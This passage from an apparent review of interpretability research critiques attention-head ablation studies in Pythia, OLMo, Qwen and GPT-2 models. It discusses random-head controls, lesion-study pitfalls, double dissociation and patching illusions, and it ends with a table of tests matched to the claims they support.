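That would be a remarkable coincidence, because a layer of 16 heads has 1,820 possible sets of four and the order of the heads is arbitrary. The only random control in the second run came from layers 6 and 7. Ablating any four heads in layer 0 might have done similar damage to that model, but the experiment did not test this.

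### Three models of about a billion parameters

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) makes the strongest case for testing each model separately. It compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts relative of OLMo that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. OLMo and OLMoE were trained on similar data, and Pythia on a different collection.

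Xu selected heads by their attention patterns. For example, a name mover had to attend from the end of the prompt more strongly to the right name than to the wrong one. Xu then mean-ablated each group of heads together and measured how often the right answer was still the model's most likely token. The table gives the damage on 500 IOI prompts in percentage points, so a negative number means the ablation helped.

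| Model | Intact accuracy | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Name movers | S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | 82 | 1 | −7 | 33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | −6 | 3 | 17 | 32 |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | −26 | 1 | 18 | −1 |

The most damaging group to ablate differs across the three models, although all three give the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on at least 99.6% of prompts.

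The groups also interact. In Pythia, ablating the name movers alone improves performance and ablating the S-inhibition heads alone lowers it by 33 points, but ablating both lowers it by 53 points and makes the model score the wrong name above the correct one on average.

Accuracy is a misleading score for OLMoE because the model ranks some other word above both names on about 41% of prompts. The 26-point accuracy gain from ablating previous-token heads must come mostly from these prompts, since the model already prefers the right name to the wrong one almost every time. Ablating the S-inhibition heads lowers OLMoE's logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, a large effect that accuracy doesn't capture.

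The Pythia result appears to conflict with that of Tigges and colleagues, who found name movers active in models of this size, but the two studies may label some of the same heads differently. Xu selected heads by attention alone, while Tigges and colleagues also required that ablating a head harm performance, and they grouped name movers with copy-suppression heads. Xu identified S-inhibition heads by their attention from the end of the prompt to the repeated name, a pattern that copy-suppression heads in Pythia may also show.

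Xu repeated the comparison on three other tasks: completing a span of years, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. The table gives the most damaging group and its damage in points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token (82) | S-inhibition (32) | Name movers (18) |
| Span of years | Heads attending to the first year (69) | No group mattered (at most 1) | Previous-token (6) |
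| Next in sequence | Heads selected for attending to the current item (38) | Heads selected for attending to the current item (81) | Previous-token (58) |
| Who lives where | Selected after excluding some heads (16) | Previous-token (32) | Previous-token (38) |

Xu says that no two of the 12 cells share a main cause with a comparable effect, but in the last row previous-token heads are the main cause in both OLMo and OLMoE, with damages of 32 and 38 points. Xu also proposes, only as a hypothesis to test on other models, that mixture-of-experts models generally rely on previous-token heads for such tasks. The evidence for this comes from three tasks in one model.

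The larger limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that Xu tested only one training run of each model. The ten runs of Pythia 160M show how much a circuit can change when only the seed differs. Xu's results are a good reason not to assume that OLMo works like Pythia, but they can't show whether architecture, training data or the seed caused the difference.

### Heads that look right and do harm

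Xu sorts the results of ablating a group of heads into five classes:

- A primary cause does more damage than any other group in that model, and at least three times as much as random heads.
- A secondary cause also does at least three times the damage of random heads, but another group does more.
- A correlate has the expected attention pattern, but ablating it does little damage, apparently because earlier layers have already worked out the answer.
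- An interferer lowers performance, so ablating it helps.
- A null result is one where the damage is no clearer than that from random heads.

The clearest examples of heads that interfere with a task were in Pythia 1B, when it had to recall who lives where. Xu selected the five heads that attended most strongly to the correct city. Ablating all five raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and ablating any one of them raised it by 13 to 23 points. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the text and only secondarily to the city. When Xu excluded heads that attend mainly to the first token and selected five others, ablating those lowered accuracy by 16.2 points.

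The same exclusion rule failed in OLMo, where all five original heads attend mainly to the first token. Three of them support the task, one interferes and one does nothing. The heads selected after the exclusion had almost no effect. Xu therefore recommends ablating every selected head individually as well as in a group. This helps find heads that interfere, though it would still miss a head that has a backup.

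### When random heads do almost as much damage

As a control, Xu ablates random heads from the same layers, with ten draws for each comparison. In OLMo, the five heads selected for continuing a sequence are all in layer 0. Ablating them lowers accuracy from 80.5% to zero, but ablating five random heads from the rest of layer 0 also lowers it by an average of 57.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 18.1.

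The ratio of the two damages is only 1.4, but the ratio could not have been higher because accuracy was already zero. The low ratio therefore doesn't show that the selected heads are unimportant.

Pythia's result on the same task shows why one random draw isn't enough. Ablating the selected heads lowered the score by 38 points. Ablating Xu's first random draw lowered it by 3.4, which makes the selected heads look 11 times as damaging. Over ten draws, the average drop was 21.0 points with a standard deviation of 29.5, and one draw lowered the score by 73, nearly twice as much as the selected heads did. Xu attributes such results to layer 0, but Pythia's five heads are in layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, so the problem is not confined to the first layer.

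Ratios can also mislead when ablating random heads has almost no effect. For name movers in OLMoE, Xu reports damage 34 times that of the random-head control, the highest ratio in the comparison. The control averages 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 5.1, so after ten draws it can't be distinguished from zero, and the ratio could be almost anything. The damage from ablating the name movers is about 3.4 standard deviations above the control average, compared with 3.9 for S-inhibition heads in Pythia, whose ratio is only 7.4. Reporting the individual draws and a score with no floor, such as the logit difference, would be safer than reporting a ratio.

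Xu suggests relying on the previous-token heads when layer 0 spoils the control. However, the table of ten-draw controls has no row for these heads, although they are the main cause in five of the 12 cells. In Pythia, ablating them lowers the score on IOI by 82 points but doesn't lower it on the span of years, which is some indirect evidence that the ablation doesn't simply break the model.

### Does GPT-2 small solve the task?

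Xu chose models of about a billion parameters partly because GPT-2 small had seemed unable to do indirect object identification (IOI). Xu reports that GPT-2 small gives the correct name the higher probability on only 57% of prompts, barely better than guessing, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported 99.3%.

The prompts don't explain the gap. In Xu's template, which begins with "When", two people "went to the" place and one gave an object to the other. One of Wang and colleagues' 15 templates differs only in beginning with "After". Both papers use both possible orders of the names, and only names that are single tokens.

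The scoring doesn't explain it either. Xu's 57% is the share of prompts on which the right name's logit is higher than the wrong name's, which is the same measure Wang and colleagues used. Xu also reports a harder test, how often the right name is the most likely of all tokens, and that figure is 13%.

The most likely explanation is that Xu tested a different model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu's companion paper, also includes a "GPT-2 124M", but that model shares only its architecture with GPT-2 small. It was trained with nanoGPT on FineWeb-10B, a sample of web text with about 10 billion tokens. In the Pythia models, name movers formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, so this model may have barely begun to learn the task.

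Xu doesn't report which weights produced the 57%, so the cause remains unconfirmed. Running the 500 prompts through OpenAI's published weights would settle the question in minutes. Size and architecture can't explain the result, because the five Stanford models have the same design as GPT-2 small and are at least 98.9% accurate on IOI. The error, if it is one, doesn't affect Xu's comparison of the three larger models, but it removes the reason for leaving small models out.

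### Shared keys and values

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that one feature of a model's design predicts how concentrated its circuits are. The feature is grouped-query attention, the sharing of one set of keys and values among several heads, which the Qwen2.5 models use and the Pythia models don't. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, most important first, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of the performance:

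| Model | IOI | Induction | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The facts are those that every model in the family knows. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's text says eight ablations instead of one.)

Venkatesh's ablations disable single heads in the Pythia models, but in the Qwen models each one removes values shared by six or seven heads and disables them all. A single ablation on IOI in Qwen therefore disables more heads than the two to five required in Pythia. For induction, six ablations could disable as many as 42 heads in the largest Qwen model, compared with 28 in the largest Pythia model. This difference in units could explain every gap between the two families except the one in factual recall, which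 is too large.

Another problem with the fact-recall result is that the decisive group in the two larger Qwen models is in layer 0, where Xu found that ablating even random heads can do great damage. Venkatesh's controls for this task were ablations in other layers, so we can't tell from them whether ablating another group in layer 0 would have had the same effect.

The low starting scores on IOI also make the comparison less reliable. Venkatesh's Pythia models had logit differences of only 0.29 to 0.55, while Xu measured 4.00 for Pythia 1B, which is between two of Venkatesh's models in size. When the starting difference is so low, a small change can count as 80% of the performance. Finally, as Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and they were given factual questions in different formats.

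Researchers could first zero each Qwen head's own result before the output projection in the existing models, so that the ablation removes the same unit in both families. Comparing the decisive group with controls from layer 0 would test whether that group is special. Venkatesh proposes training matched models with and without shared keys and values to isolate the effect of sharing. Each design would need to be trained with several seeds, because the ten runs of Pythia 160M differ so much.

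## Whether damage shows what a part does

If removing the same type of head made every one of those matched models fail at a task, the finding would carry over between models, but it would still only describe what the models can't do without the head. A study of a machine that engineers fully understand shows that even large, specific and repeatable damage doesn't prove that the removed part performs the task, a conclusion found in many papers about heads.

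### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. In their lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on, started each of three video games, and checked whether the chip drew the first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
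|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and some games need that circuit before the first frame. No transistor is specialised for a game, though someone who saw only these results might conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. Jonas and Kording call the finding grossly misleading and think it unlikely to generalise to other games.

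The mistake is to describe the transistors in terms of games, when the chip's design divides the work into operations such as addition. Better statistics would not have corrected this. The simulated chip is deterministic, so damaging a given transistor has the same effect every time, and for 186 transistors the damage stops one game while the other two still start. "School mathematics" may describe what an attention head does as poorly as a game describes what a transistor does.

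Jonas and Kording say that they would have learned more from lesions if they had controlled which code the chip was running, for example by having it repeat one mathematical operation. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped them, because they could then have looked for adders. Language-model researchers can get some of this control with counterfactual prompts that differ in a single feature.

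### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long known that one lesion and one failed task prove little, since the failed task may simply be harder than the ones the patient can still do. They look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task 1 but not task 2 and another does the reverse. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives an example from reading. One patient could read every regular word and every made-up word but only 47% of irregular words. Another could read 90% of real words but not the simplest made-up ones. Many researchers concluded that people read by two routes, one that applies spelling rules and one that looks up whole words.

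Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for the same pattern in how language models copy text. They used patching to rank attention heads twice, once by how much each head helped copy the next random token and once by how much it promoted later tokens of a multi-token name. Promoting later tokens suggests that a head copies the whole concept. The researchers then mean-ablated the top heads in each ranking. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the token-copying heads ruined the model's ability to copy nonsense but not its ability to translate. Ablating the concept-copying heads made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but not at copying nonsense. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, because either route can do this.

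The errors also fit the two roles. With 32 token-copying heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Such errors are much better evidence about roles than a drop in accuracy, because the type of error follows from what the heads supposedly do. Two other models behaved like Llama-2-7B, except that ablating token-copying heads had less clear effects in Pythia 6.9B.

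By comparison, ablating Bair and colleagues' mathematics heads barely affected performance on the general tests, which is a single dissociation. Ablating Huang's heads in GPT-2 small did not clearly produce even a single dissociation.

A double dissociation can still mislead. Suppose two tasks depend on one shared resource. Task 1 works well until half of the resource is gone and then collapses, while task 2 declines steadily:

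| Share of the resource removed | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | 60% |
| 80% | 5% | 20% |

Both tasks depend on a single resource, and the large lesion harms both more than the small one does. The result can still look like a double dissociation, because the model is better at task 1 than task 2 after the small lesion and better at task 2 than task 1 after the large one. To rule out this single-resource explanation, a researcher should compare the two lesions on each task separately. One lesion should do more damage to task 1, and the other should do more damage to task 2.

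This comparison also avoids having to put damage to different tasks on a common scale. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared how much ablating single heads and layers damaged comprehension and production, but had to withdraw its index for individual components because the index depended on how the two scores were scaled.

Even a double dissociation that passes this check doesn't prove that a network has separate modules. Bullinaria trained networks with one hidden layer on regular and irregular patterns, then damaged the networks. Damage that was spread over the whole network could produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular patterns and rare regular ones, although the network had no separate parts for them.

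Searching through many lesions can also turn up apparent double dissociations in a network with only one mechanism. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes such a network, in which the apparent dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. If the difference in damage between two tasks follows a normal curve, about 230 of 10,000 random sets of heads will lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, and about as many will lie that far below it. A researcher could pick one set from each tail and mistake the pair for evidence of separate mechanisms. Testing the sets on held-out prompts would not expose this mistake if the difference in damage is real, because it would recur on new prompts.

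The best protection is to predict the dissociation before running the ablations and to test it on tasks that weren't used to choose the heads, as Feucht and colleagues did. Testing on separate tasks matters because a deficit on one task often doesn't appear on another. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports on 18 sets of heads, each chosen because removing it made a model's answers on one task resemble a language impairment. Only one set also produced the intended impairment on a second task.

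### Four tests of a head's role

Dissociations show only which tasks fail. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, also tested what a head's output contains and whether that output has the same effect in another prompt. The study used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B models and 25 short questions of each of five kinds: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties such as being odd or prime, dates, and clock times.

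1. **Necessity.** Zero the head at every position and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer falls, compared with the largest fall on any other kind of question.
2. **Readability.** Train a simple classifier to identify the kind of question from the head's output.
3. **Repair.** Zero the head, then restore its original output only at the prompt's tokens or only at the answer's tokens, to find out when the model needs it.
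4. **Transfer.** Copy the head's output from a prompt that requires one operation into a matched prompt that requires another, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

Quirke searched for sets of five heads in 18 combinations of model and question type, counting factual questions as a sixth type. In 13 of them, the chosen set was clearly selective. The classifiers identified the question type from the five heads' combined output 76% to 93% of the time, but random heads from the same layers separated the types at least as well. Being able to read the question type from the selected heads' output is therefore no reason to think that those heads are special.

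The clock-time questions in Qwen show that the tests can give conflicting results. Two examples are "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?" (8:00) and "What time is it 3 hours before 5:00?" (2:00). Ablating the five selected heads did 1.875 nats of damage on such questions and at most 0.486 on any other kind. Restoring the output of the leading head, 0.0, at the prompt's tokens repaired 0.82 of the damage from ablating it, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 0.06. These results are consistent with head 0.0 carrying information from the question about whether to add or subtract, but they don't establish that it does.

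If the head's output carries the operation, copying it from an "after" question into a "before" question should make the "after" question's answer more likely. It raised that answer's log-probability by 1.209 nats, more than tripling its probability. As a control, Quirke also copied the output between two questions that required the same operation, which can't introduce a new one. This still raised the log-probability of the source question's answer by 1.338 nats, so changing the operation had an effect of −0.129 nats beyond the control. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely. The head's output seems to carry a lot of general information about the prompt, and these results don't show that it carries the operation specifically.

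Other heads that the model needed while reading the prompt failed the transfer test too:

| Model and question type | Head | Share of damage repaired at the prompt | Change in the source answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, number properties | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
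| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

Quirke ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and most of these results have no confidence intervals. To check that the method could detect a transferable state, Quirke tried two positive controls. The first used a function vector, a direction extracted from worked examples of a task. Adding this vector to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. The second used a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model stored the operation in a compact state, and changing that state switched the operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest control.

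Neither control matches the main experiment, in which one head's output had to override an explicit instruction in a large model. When Quirke tried to override an explicit instruction with the function vector, the success rate stayed at zero. A state known to be reusable can therefore fail to override an instruction, so a head that fails may still carry the operation.

A head can also fail a transfer test because it needs other heads to have an effect. For example, induction head 5.5 in GPT-2 small matters for the IOI task but restores almost nothing by itself. Quirke's results are good evidence that necessity, readability and repair don't guarantee transfer. They are weak evidence that the heads lack the role in question, which Quirke does not claim.

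### When a transfer succeeds

A successful transfer can be misleading too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values and then an output:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3=x$$

The first value has no effect on the output. The second could have an effect but is always zero, so only the third normally determines the output. Patching from $x=5$ into $x=1$, but only along the direction that combines the first two values equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as if the patch had replaced the input. The difference in the first value, which normally has no effect, has made the second value nonzero. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

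They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching along it would make the model swap the two names in the IOI task. Patching the direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this last check also rejects correct answers. In the toy network, the third value clearly carries the input, but if one removes the part of its direction that the output weights ignore, the same patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5. They also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they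 regard as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in the logit difference matters even if the chosen name rarely changes, because several components contribute to the answer.

Wu and colleagues are right about the check, but their objection doesn't explain how one direction can have a large effect when the whole layer has almost none. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a general explanation in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proving that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the GPT-2 example, the rest of the layer would contribute about −55%.

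Training that rewards a larger effect will favour such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained for the effect that the network itself produces, changing nothing else, most of the excess disappeared. Researchers who report the effect of a learned direction should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole activation.

The same issue arises in editing facts. Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small change to a layer's weights can replace a fact whether or not patching had located the fact in that layer. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so an edit can also work through a dormant pathway. If they are right, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stored the original fact, and the localisation could still be correct even though it didn't predict where edits work.

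### Other prompts, other roles

A component can look unnecessary because the prompts are too easy. An independent researcher tested Qwen1.5-1.8B on a prompt that lists peach, orange, grape and mango, then counts off "1 Peach 1 Orange 1 Grape and 1", so the missing fruit is mango. In an altered prompt, the count includes peach, mango and grape, in that order, so the missing fruit is orange.

| Prompt | Logit difference for the right answer, intact | Layer 12 attention ablated |
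|---|---|---|
| Original order | 9.35 | 92.6% of the intact value |
| Altered order | 10.72 | −0.08 |

The researcher concluded that the computation is redundant on normal prompts and becomes necessary when the input is altered. A simpler explanation may be that the two prompts test different abilities. The original prompt counts off the fruits in the order of the list, so the model can find the last one by copying the list. In the altered prompt, the model has to work out which fruit is missing, and layer 12 may have no backup for that. A single pair of prompts isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but testing other lists in a scrambled order could help.

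Testing a head only on prompts written for one task can also miss most of what it does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for viewing a head's attention across a broad sample of text, which they used on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They report that a head's behaviour on such text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. For example, earlier work identified a head that helps calculate line width by attending from each line break to the previous one. On broad text, the same head also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of years such as 1776.

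"Rarely" is a judgement from case studies, and these observations of attention don't show how much the model depends on each behaviour. But other researchers who inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small reached a similar view, estimating that more than 90% perform several tasks. This is now easy to check in open models, since *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

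### What each claim needs

The further evidence a researcher needs depends on what they want to say about the head:

| Claim | Further test |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't need the head for this task | Ablate it on altered prompts that rule out shortcuts, and together with possible backups |
| The head serves this task in particular | Find heads with the opposite pattern of damage, and compare both sets on each task |
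| The head supplies a certain piece of information | Patch from a prompt that differs only in that information |
| The model needs the head while reading the question | Restore its output at the prompt's tokens only, then at the answer's tokens only |
| The head's output selects the operation | Transfer it to another prompt, with same-operation and same-answer controls and a known case that the test can detect |
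| A learned direction represents a feature | Compare its effect with that of patching the whole activation |
| This is what the head does in general | Test the description on ordinary text |

McDougall and colleagues' test of copy suppression in head 10.7 is a good example to follow for the last claim, because its result also shows how much of the head's effect on ordinary text the description leaves out.
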